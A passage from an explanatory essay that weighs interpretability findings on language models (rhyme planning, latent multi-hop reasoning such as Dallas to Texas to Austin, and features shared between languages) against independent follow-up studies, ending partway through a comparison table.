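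Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an". When they froze all the other features to isolate this direct effect, it was much weaker than the full effect. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. They reply that models also choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer "is 1" is hard to regard as a stock phrase.

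Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 of their models. When they steered the models at the question mark, for instance from the answer "eye" towards "heart", the models used "an" less often and "a" more often. Choosing an article to fit the next noun is backward planning as both papers define it, but it requires far less foresight than composing a line around its last word.

### Why the verdicts differ

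The studies of rhyme disagree less about what the models do than about what to call planning.

| Study | Models | Intervention | What it treats as evidence of planning | Result for rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppress features for a later word | The next word, a word in between and the later word all change | Improvisation on the carrot line |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B parameters | Add a rhyme-family vector at the last word or newline | The rhyme changes and the line leads up to it more often than chance | Planning in all, but pronounced newline effects only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
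| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Change rhyme-sound features at the end of line one | The rhyme changes and the new line makes the new rhyme easier to reach | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Suppress and add features at each token | The effect peaks at one position | Peak just before the rhyme word, none at the newline |
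| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Copy the state of the last word or newline from another run | Copying the newline changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |

Whether the Qwen models plan depends heavily on how planning is defined. Maar and colleagues counted them as planners, Hanna and Ameisen found forward but little backward planning, and Ma and Rui found no active planning site at the newline. Yet all three studies found that changing a Qwen model's state at the end of the first line can change the rhyme of the second, at least in the larger models.

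They disagree about what follows from that. Maar and colleagues argue that if a position held no planning representation for a later word, changing that position would not predictably alter the later word. This inference credits the model with planning too readily when the position is the last word of the first line. Replacing "fright" with "fear" in the prompt would also change the later rhyme predictably, because the model would read a different word and rhyme with that. Steering the last word may do much the same thing inside the model. The newline is a better place to test for planning because the word to be rhymed is not there, so any rhyme information the model uses from the newline must have reached that position through earlier computation.

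But Ma and Rui's newline experiment would miss a model that chose "rabbit" at the last word of the first line or after the first few words of the second. They also measured only the final rhyme, so their positive result for Gemma-3-27B shows forward planning but doesn't establish that the model builds the line around its ending.

The results on backward planning in Qwen do conflict, but the tests differ in sensitivity. In Maar and colleagues' test, only the wording of the second line can restore the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering supplies the new rhyme whichever line the model is completing, so the wording can have less effect. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number, so the steering may have left some of the original rhyme in place. Running both tests on the same couplets would show whether the difference comes from the models or the methods.

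Tokenisation also matters in a smaller way. Gemma's tokeniser splits the comma and the line break at the end of a line into two tokens, while Qwen's and Llama's combine them into one. But this alone can't explain why Gemma-3-27B uses the newline, because smaller Gemma-3 models tokenise the text the same way and don't use it. The effect isn't an artefact of transcoders either, since neither Maar and colleagues nor Ma and Rui used any.

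### Does planning grow with scale?

Model size explains some of the differences between the studies. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improved as Qwen-3 models got larger, and that forward planning developed first. Maar and colleagues also found that larger models scored higher on measures of planning, as did models given extra training to follow instructions.

The March 2025 papers did not predict this growth with scale, so it does not count in favour of circuit tracing. The poetry case study covers a single model and makes no claim about size, and Lindsey and colleagues left later work to determine how far their mechanisms extend. Other studies answered that question for model size. Even an advance prediction would have earned little credit, because larger models do better at most language tasks, including rhyming.

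The simple version of the trend also has exceptions. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline, though the smaller Gemma-3-27B does. Gemma2 9B responds to newline steering, while Ma and Rui found no effect from patching the newline in the larger Gemma-3-12B. Size alone can't explain these differences, so the models' design or training must also matter.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a cause that could lead to a riskier prediction. During ordinary training, a model always receives the correct previous word, even if it would have chosen a different one. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets "an" from the training text, so the failure does little harm. A model trained on its own output has to continue from its bad choices, so training may push it harder to plan. If this is right, two models of the same size should plan to different degrees depending on how they were trained. Researchers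 could record that prediction before testing a new pair of models.

### How independent are the later studies?

The Qwen-3 study and the study of 23 models are not fully independent checks. Michael Hanna carried out the Qwen-3 study as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and his co-author, Ameisen, worked on both March 2025 papers. Callum McDougall, now at Google DeepMind, is an author of both the study of 23 models and the original study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two teams also thank members of each other's groups for comments or conversations.

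This overlap matters most when a result favours the original finding. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet result went largely against that finding, so a wish to defend the earlier work is unlikely to explain it. The overlap matters more for Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal, but their measurements don't depend on Anthropic's transcoder or feature labels, and they have released their data and code.

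Studies by Nainani and colleagues, Jacopin, and Ma and Rui share no authors with the March 2025 papers. Of the three, only Ma and Rui's found a model that uses the newline as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to. They used another company's model and no transcoders, so their result is the best independent support for the finding. That support is limited because it comes from five pairs of prompts and one model out of 14, and Maar and colleagues had already reported the newline effect in that model.

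### The five questions applied to planning

1. What exactly is the claim? Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents possible rhyme words at the newline, ends its line with one of them and chooses earlier words to suit it. The intervention predictions concern that model and mostly succeeded. The transfer prediction, that other companies' models also form candidate rhymes before the line begins, holds in a weak form for the larger models, where probes can read the coming rhyme at the newline. The stronger version, in which a model uses what is stored there, has held in very few.

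2. Who stated it before looking? Nobody at Anthropic did, since the researchers expected improvisation. The headline finding is an explanation of a graph they had already seen. The switch to "habit" and the change of wording before it are use-novel, but no dated record shows that the researchers predicted them.

3. Did it follow from the hard core? No. The hard core is equally compatible with improvisation, as Gemma-2-2B's handling of the carrot line illustrates. The idea that similar circuits recur across models did imply that planning at the newline should turn up elsewhere. It has turned up in two Gemma models and is missing from most of the others tested, so that idea gets only modest support.

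4. How likely was it on earlier evidence? Some trace of the coming rhyme was fairly likely, given earlier work on decoding future tokens. That the model would choose between two particular words before the line and adjust its phrasing to the choice was much less likely, and even the people running the experiment did not expect it. The experiments that separate "rabbit" from "habit" therefore deserve more weight than any demonstration that a model's state contains information about a rhyme.

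5. Who tested it, and by what different means? Five later studies used sparse autoencoders, two kinds of transcoder, steering vectors, probes and activation patching. Patching and steering without transcoders both confirmed that Gemma-3-27B uses a rhyme stored at the newline, which answers the worry that Anthropic's tool had created the effect. The claim that a model builds a whole line around a chosen word has less support. The evidence for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from Anthropic's own experiments, and tests of it in other models have given conflicting results.

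## Worked example: multi-hop reasoning

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each step a hop and the unstated middle term, Texas, the bridge entity. Language models can often do this when they write out their steps, but it is less obvious whether they do it latently, within the computation that produces a single token. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku does, but they say prior work had already shown genuine multi-hop reasoning "to varying degrees in different contexts".

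### What researchers had found by 2024

In February 2024, thirteen months before Anthropic's papers, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for both hops in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*). They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

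To test the first hop, they measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed to "Stevie" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their score for layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell} = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}},$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the state after that layer and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses at the very end to turn a state into word scores. This is roughly the log probability the model would give "Stevie" if it had to answer straight from layer $\ell$. They then changed the phrase to refer to someone else, for instance "the singer of 'Thriller'", and checked whether the score fell. At the best layer it fell in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, where chance would give 50%.

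For the second hop, they shifted the internal state slightly in the direction that raised this score fastest, then checked whether the model's answer became more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer it did in 61% to 65% of cases, and larger models did no better. Both tests succeeded on the same prompt about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely between types of prompt. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts.

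This is moderate evidence, because the nudge shows which way the answer would move but not how much the answer normally depends on the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues wrote that the two-hop pathway might not largely determine the output, and that models may combine several pathways, from shallow word association to multi-hop reasoning. Anthropic's Dallas graph later showed such a combination.

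Biran, Gottesman and colleagues asked in *Hopping Too Late* (June 2024) where in a model each hop takes place. They built 82,020 two-hop queries and studied samples of them in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. Their main tool, Patchscopes, copies the model's state at one position into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the state represents. If the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" makes the model write about John Lennon, that state contains the bridge entity.

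It did so in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the model had answered correctly. The bridge entity usually appeared in early layers, and the final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8 of 40 on average, and the answer around layer 17.

Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both of the facts involved. The bridge entity was readable in 41% to 78% of these, compared with 46% to 75% of the questions the models got right. So a model can recall the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, and still fail to use it to reach the answer, Yoko Ono.

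Biran and colleagues suspected that the models sometimes retrieved the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact needed for the second hop. To test this, they copied the state from a later layer back into an earlier one and continued the computation from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, which supports their explanation. But the test was generous, because they counted a question as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs.

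### The shortcut problem

A correct answer does not show that a model reasoned in two steps. If "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appeared together in its training texts, the model may connect them directly and answer a two-step question about her correctly without the intermediate step.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such cases. They discarded every question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232 questions. They scored each model only on questions for which it could state both facts and which it could not answer from part of the wording alone.

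They tested 41 models, and the results depended heavily on the bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger relative of Haiku, answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 84.5%. When the bridge was a year, as in "The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in [someone's] birth year was", they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. Both models' overall scores were around 8%, mostly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions had a year as the bridge and only 166 had a country. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its steps.

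Shortcuts raised the scores substantially. The models' average score was about three times as high on a comparable set of questions without these precautions. Yang and her co-authors also checked 468 questions in an older dataset that asked about the capital of a celebrity's country. For every question, the celebrity and the capital appeared together somewhere in a single public collection of training text.

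The Dallas prompt would have failed this filter too, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents. The answer "Austin" doesn't show whether a model used Texas as an intermediate step. To find out, a researcher has to choose different questions, as in the November 2024 study, or look inside the model.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that pushes the model to name a capital. Together, these groups raise the score of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features that promote that word. The Dallas features also link directly to the "say Austin" features, a connection Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut.

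The labels simplify what the features do. One of the "capital" features also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and one of the "Texas" features typically responds to text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by the role they seemed to play in this prompt, which is reasonable but could be mistaken.

The researchers tested each group of features by clamping it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model's answers also changed in sensible ways. It named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed, and produced words that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

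These results show that the model handles the place and the request for a capital separately. They are weaker evidence that Texas carries information from Dallas to the answer. A model with a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would also stop saying "Austin" if its Dallas features were suppressed, and it might well name another capital if it still had features for naming capitals. Clamping could also partly explain why the Texas features weakened after Dallas was suppressed. To show that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, the researchers had to change the Texas features directly.

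### Swapping Texas for California

In the California experiment, the researchers took the replacement features from the Oakland prompt, whose graph matched the Dallas one except that California replaced Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This was the riskiest test in the case study because the two-step account implied one specific answer and several others were possible.

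| Answer after the swap | What it would have suggested |
|---|---|
| Austin | The Texas features contribute little, and the model relies on the direct link or on something the graph missed |
| California, or a city there that is not the capital | The features set a topic, but the model does not combine them with the request for a capital |
| The capital of some third state, or nonsense | The intervention disrupted the model without replacing the bridge entity |
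| Sacramento | The model uses whatever state these features represent to find the capital |

Any of the first three answers would have counted against the two-step account, though the researchers could have blamed an incomplete transcoder for "Austin".

The swap could also have produced "Sacramento" without a second hop. The researchers found the California features on a prompt whose answer was Sacramento, so some of those features may push the model towards that word directly. The inhibition results make this less likely, at least for Texas, because the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers suppressed "say a capital". The Texas features were therefore not enough by themselves to produce "Austin". A more direct check would be to make the same swap on "Fact: the largest city in the state containing Dallas is". The answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles if the features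 represent California, but to Sacramento if they mainly promote that word.

The swap also worked with places other than U.S. states, but in those cases the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. That makes sense, because the prompt asks about "the state containing Dallas", and the later features may work best with input from a U.S. state.

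But the transcoder may also have captured fewer of the features that represent the other places, so the researchers would have needed to amplify the ones they had. If the first explanation is right, country features should need less amplification on a prompt that asks for the capital of a country than on the Dallas prompt. If the transcoder is the cause, the change of wording should make little difference. The need for extra amplification is consistent with the two-step account, but the account did not predict it, and Lindsey and colleagues offered their explanation after seeing the result.

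### Does "both paths operate" exclude anything?

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" the shortcut. This may well be true, but it is hard to refute. If the answer had stayed "Austin" after the swap, someone could have said that the shortcut was dominant on this prompt. When it changed to "Sacramento", the two-step path was dominant. Because the conclusion allows for both outcomes, either one gives it little support.

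Suppose the score of "Austin" receives an amount $m$ through Texas and an amount $s$ directly from Dallas. Pure two-step reasoning means $s = 0$, and pure memorisation means $m = 0$. The claim that both paths operate means only that $m$ and $s$ are greater than zero. Since a measurement on a large model is almost never exactly zero, the claim rules out very little.

The claim becomes testable once someone states how large each contribution is. Suppose a graph shows that Texas adds 6 points to the score of "Austin" and the direct link adds 2. Setting the Texas features to zero and changing nothing else should lower the score by about 6 points. If the score fell by only 1 point, the graph would be wrong about the relative importance of the two paths. Attribution graphs already contain such numbers, but their quantitative predictions become unreliable over many layers.

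The swap cannot replace this measurement because it doesn't show how much the Texas path contributes to the answer without intervention. It pushes Texas below zero and adds California at the same time, and a strong enough push might change the answer even if the model normally relies mostly on the direct link. The swap does show that the model can use the state to find the capital, and that this path can override the direct link.

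The shortcut may also be partly an artifact of the cross-layer transcoder, which tends to skip steps. If so, the two-step path is more important than it appears in the graph, and the finding that two paths coexist is partly a product of the method.

### The same prompt in Gemma

In *circuit-tracer*, which demonstrates the software library of that name, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma-2 2B. Using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, they found features for Texas on the Dallas prompt and for California on the Oakland prompt. They also labelled a group of features "capital cities / say a capital city", so this detail of the Claude graph seems to have a counterpart in Gemma.

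They then multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California ones to ten times their original value, in layers 16 to 21. This lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the most likely next word, at 30%. The second most likely was "San", at 11%, which is probably the start of a name such as San Francisco or San Diego. If so, the California features raised the scores of several Californian cities, and the request for a capital made Sacramento the most likely of them. We would expect this result if the features represent the state and do not simply promote its capital.

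The remaining 9% for "Austin" could come from a direct link like the one in Claude, or from Texas features that the transcoder missed. Hanna and colleagues do not discuss whether Gemma has such a link. They also report no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would be useful for an intervention this strong.

The result transferred to another company's model, which is probably much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the test is narrow, because Lindsey and Ameisen are among the authors, the method is the same, and the experiment again concerns Dallas and Oakland. The prompt has become a standard exercise. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several days spent annotating the prompt's graph by hand. More work on this one prompt cannot show how often models reason in two steps.

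Results from larger samples are less consistent. The country and year results of November 2024 suggest that a good model can use some kinds of bridge entity but almost never uses others, even when it knows the facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models resolve the hops in order from layer to layer, as the sequence Dallas, Texas, Austin suggests. It examines questions with up to four hops, including some that models get wrong despite knowing every fact involved. The order in the Dallas graph matches what Biran and colleagues found, but it describes only some cases of multi-hop recall if the final answer can emerge in an earlier layer than the bridge entity.

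### The five questions applied to multi-hop reasoning

1. What exactly is the claim? The general phenomenon is that a language model can recall an unstated intermediate fact and use it to reach an answer. The case study adds that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this for Dallas by way of Texas, that it has separate features for naming a capital, and that a direct link from Dallas contributes as well. The intervention prediction about California succeeded. The transfer prediction, that other models also represent the state before they name its capital, held in Gemma-2 2B.

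2. Who stated it before looking? Yang, Biran and their colleagues described the general phenomenon in 2024, with data from seven models between them. Anthropic's researchers can't claim it as a new fact. There is no dated forecast of the details, but the switch to "Sacramento" is use-novel.

3. Did it follow from the hard core? A chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a circuit made of features, but so is a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The graph contains both, so the hard core did not favour either. The recurrence of the Texas step in Gemma does follow from the idea that similar circuits appear in different models, and it gives that idea some support.

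4. How likely was it on earlier evidence? The Texas step was quite likely. Models had done well on questions with a country as the bridge, and a U.S. state is a similar kind of bridge. Suppose a well-informed reader in early 2025 gave it a probability of 0.8, and suppose the swap would produce "Sacramento" with probability 0.7 if the model uses the Texas step and 0.05 if it doesn't. The result would then raise the reader's confidence to

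$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2} \approx 0.98.$$

The test was severe, but it mostly confirmed what the reader already believed. The method also had a precedent. Biran and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Sakarvadia and others that injected the representation of a known bridge entity into a model to improve its answers. Anthropic's experiment went further by injecting the wrong entity, and the model gave the answer that matched it.

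5. Who tested it, and by what different means? The general phenomenon has good support from researchers who used no transcoders, but most of that support came before the case study and so cannot count as confirmation of a prediction made in it. The added details have less. Both swaps come from overlapping groups of researchers who used the same kind of transcoder, and the evidence for the shortcut comes from the graph of a single prompt in a model that outsiders cannot open.

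## Worked example: features shared between languages

As with multi-hop reasoning, researchers had found much of this mechanism before Anthropic published its graphs. A model that answers questions in English, French and Chinese could have separate machinery for each language. It could translate everything into English, work out the answer in English and translate it back. Or it could use concepts that belong to no particular language. By March 2025 there was good evidence against fully separate machinery, and the main argument was about what role English played.

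### What researchers already knew

Anthropic's team had reported features shared between languages ten months earlier, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found many features that responded to the same concept in several languages. A Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on text in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, according to Anthropic's summary. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen worked on both this study and the circuit-tracing papers, so they had good reason to expect shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

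The argument about English began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). They studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate "fleur", the French for "flower". The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to read word scores directly from the middle layers, as Yang and colleagues did when they looked for bridge entities. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Then the probability of the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer.

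Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English first, because most of the middle-layer state pointed in directions that hardly affect the next word, so it contained much more than an English word.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued for a more English-centred view. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the middle layers. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, a model built for 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four. It appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

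They also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Steering vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. If the models had used language-neutral concepts, vectors from either language should have worked about equally well.

Other evidence suggested that models share concepts between languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent plurals, past tense and other grammatical categories in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each category and language, they trained a classifier on the model's middle layer and selected the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. Up to half of these features overlapped between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 sampled languages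 that mark grammatical gender.

To test whether the classifiers depended on this overlap, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in two or more languages. For Llama 3, average classifier performance fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

A well-informed reader in early 2025 would therefore have expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to share features between languages. That reader would have known much less about how these features work together to produce an answer, or how much the model favours English.

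### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features responded to signs of the language, such as an opening quotation mark in a French text, and made the model choose a word from that language.

The researchers grouped 27 features into nodes they labelled multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active on every prompt and still have too little influence on one of the answers to survive pruning. So the counts are better evidence that the model represents smallness the same way in each language than that it follows the same steps to the answer. They also don't measure how much of the whole computation is shared, because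 the researchers counted only features they had already put in multilingual groups.

The graphs miss an important step because the method treats attention as fixed. The features for opposites seem to help turn "small" into "large" by changing which tokens the model's attention heads attend to. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their approach. The evidence for this step therefore has to come from interventions.

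They divided the task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language, and changed each one separately.

- To change the operation, they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, though only when they injected the new features at several times their normal strength.
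- To change the operand, they replaced features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model answered with the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- To change the language, they replaced the early features that detect it. The model gave the same answer in a different language.

The first two experiments could easily have failed. If the model used separate machinery for Chinese prompts, features from an English prompt should have had no effect or produced nonsense. If the features for heat had been tied to English, the model might have answered a Chinese question with the English word "cold". Instead, it expressed the new meaning in the original language, which is strong evidence against separate machinery.

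The experiments provide much less evidence about the role of English. If Claude translated a Chinese prompt into something like English, found the answer and translated it back, inserting English-derived features for "hot" would also produce the Chinese word for "cold". The result therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

A better test would take features for heat from a Chinese prompt and insert them into the English and French prompts. These features should work about as well as English-derived ones if the concepts are language-neutral, but less well if English is central, as Schut and colleagues found for steering vectors in other models. Lindsey and colleagues describe swapping the operation and the operand only with features from English prompts.

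### Measuring the overlap

Three translations of one question cannot show how common shared features are. For a broader estimate, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, they recorded which features were active anywhere in the text and compared the translations layer by layer. Their measure is intersection over union, the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either:

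$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose an English paragraph about beekeeping activates 100 features in some layer, its French translation activates 80, and 60 are active in both. The two texts then activate $100 + 80 - 60 = 120$ different features, and the overlap is $60/120 = 0.5$.

Some features respond to almost any text, so Lindsey and colleagues made the same comparison between unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. If the beekeeping paragraph and a French paragraph about tax law share 20 features out of 160, their overlap is 0.125. The difference between 0.5 and 0.125 reflects shared meaning.

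Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. This fits the idea that a model first assembles words from tokens, then works with more abstract concepts, and finally turns those back into tokens.

The measure can also fall for reasons that have little to do with shared concepts. If the French translation activated 140 features instead of 80, but still shared the same 60 with the English, the overlap would drop to $60/180 = 0.33$. This could happen if the tokeniser broke French words into more pieces and the model needed extra features to reassemble them.

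Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, revisited the measurements and found that overlap also increased with the length of the sample. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might activate more irrelevant features, such as those for position in the text, whatever the text means. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

To separate these, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. Irrelevant activations should affect both comparisons about equally, since the last sentences are not longer on average than the first. A fuller representation should make the last sentences overlap more than the first, and they did. Between unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first, as expected if the features had become more specific to each topic.

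This is a good example of a test in which the researchers worked out what each explanation implied and the result could have contradicted the one they favoured. But the two researchers present it as preliminary, and both had worked on the original paper. The result also means that no single overlap figure describes a model, because the figure depends on how much text the researchers used.

### Did anyone predict that sharing grows with scale?

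According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference was especially clear for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which do not share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that shared representations are linked to a model's capabilities.

The researchers did not claim to have predicted this, and the evidence from earlier work was mixed. Brinkmann and colleagues pointed out that a model saves parameters by learning one feature for plurals instead of one for each language. A small model has fewer parameters to spare, so one could have predicted that small models share *more* features. Schut and colleagues suggested that smaller models might pass more words through English because they have less space for representations. But the 35-billion-parameter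 Aya did so less than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the mix of training languages must matter too. Wendler and colleagues had found much the same pattern in Llama-2 at all three sizes.

It would have been fairly risky to predict, before the study, that larger models would share more features between languages. Nobody seems to have recorded such a prediction. The published result compares two models, which may differ in training as well as size, and each needed its own transcoder. A transcoder with many features may split one concept into an English feature and a French one, which lowers the measured overlap even if the model itself processes them in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this splitting makes their method underestimate how far mechanisms generalise.

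The comparison suggests a good prediction for other researchers to test, that the overlap in features between languages rises with model size. They could fit transcoders of comparable quality to five sizes of one model family, all trained on the same text. The claim would be weaker if overlap did not rise with size, or rose only because the larger models had better transcoders.

### Could "English by default" have been wrong?

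Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position in the dispute about English. They conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features but that English is its default output language. The summary for general readers refers to a universal "language of thought" and omits the qualification about English.

The evidence that English is the default comes from connections in the graphs. The multilingual features for largeness often had stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Answers in other languages depended more on features that promote a particular word in a particular language. The features for English quotation marks instead suppressed other features that would have lowered the score of "large" and raised the scores of its equivalents in other languages.

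This account explains how Schut and colleagues could see English words in the middle layers of a model that uses shared concepts. Suppose a multilingual feature for beehives adds 3 points to the score of "hive" and 2 points to "ruche", the French word. At a middle layer, the logit lens would show "hive", although the feature isn't specific to English. If a later feature for French output adds 4 points to "ruche", the model writes "ruche". Someone using only the logit lens could wrongly conclude that the model had translated the word from English.

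The explanation is plausible but not new. Wendler and colleagues reached nearly the same position in February 2024, when they proposed that Llama-2 uses concepts biased towards English. Lindsey and colleagues add a more detailed account of how the bias might work in one model.

The middle position is also hard to refute with the evidence that divided the two sides, because almost any mixture of those results would be consistent with both sides being partly right. Shared grammatical features support the "multilingual" part, and better steering with English vectors supports the "default" part.

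The more specific claim about connections was easier to disprove. It would have been wrong if the features for largeness had been linked equally strongly to English, French and Chinese words. It also implies that suppressing the features for English quotation marks on the English prompt should make the model more likely to answer in another language. If the default comes from the amount of English in the training text, it should weaken in models trained on less English. Wendler and colleagues had already proposed testing this, and Lindsey and colleagues list it as an open question without predicting the answer.

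### Changing the training languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained four 12-layer models on web text and four 4-layer models on simple stories, varying the share of English from 90% to 20%, at which point all five languages had equal shares. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal parts of the four languages other than English.

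They then trained cross-layer transcoders and gave each feature a score for how evenly it responds to different languages:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active text samples that are in language $l$. They rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1. A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. If a feature responds equally to French and German and to nothing else, its score is $\log 2/\log 5 \approx 0.43$.

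In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The same pattern appeared in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. It also appeared in the model trained without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Shared features can therefore form without English or any other dominant language.

This was a risky test of the idea that models work in their main training language, since the model without English had no main language. The result favours the idea that languages share concepts, but it doesn't show that a model trained mostly on English treats all languages equally. The score also doesn't measure whether a shared feature has stronger links to English words.

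The evidence on whether English is the hub connecting other languages is mixed. As the share of English in training rose, the overlap between English features and those of other languages increased from 77% to 84%. This suggests that the model's representations of other languages move towards English when it dominates the training text. But the other languages overlapped even more with one another, at 89%. If English were the hub, each language should overlap most with English.

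Harrasse and colleagues also found that the dominant language had fewer features that were active on a large proportion of its text. They interpret this as a sign that English is the default and needs less explicit marking, in line with what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude. They had read the earlier paper before proposing this, so it's better to treat it as a compatible observation than as a confirmed prediction. Even the models trained on equal amounts of each language did better in English. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this partly to the tokeniser, which broke Arabic words into small fragments although it was also trained on balanced text. So an advantage for English can have causes other than the amount of English in a model's training text.

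Their attempts to change the output language only partly succeeded. They removed late-layer features for one language and added those for another, which made the correct word in the new language much more likely. They usually had to change more features or try a range of intervention strengths to make it the top choice. They only sometimes found early features for a language's quotation marks like those in Claude.

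The 4-layer model lacked the rise and fall in scores; all its layers scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop the pattern. That fits Anthropic's comparison, but the smaller models were also trained on stories instead of web text. The largest model in the study has about a billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether sharing keeps growing in models as large as those in everyday use.

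The results fit the competing accounts to different degrees.

| Result | Separate machinery for each language | Concepts centred on the main training language | Shared concepts that favour no language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for "hot" from an English prompt give the right opposite in Chinese | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
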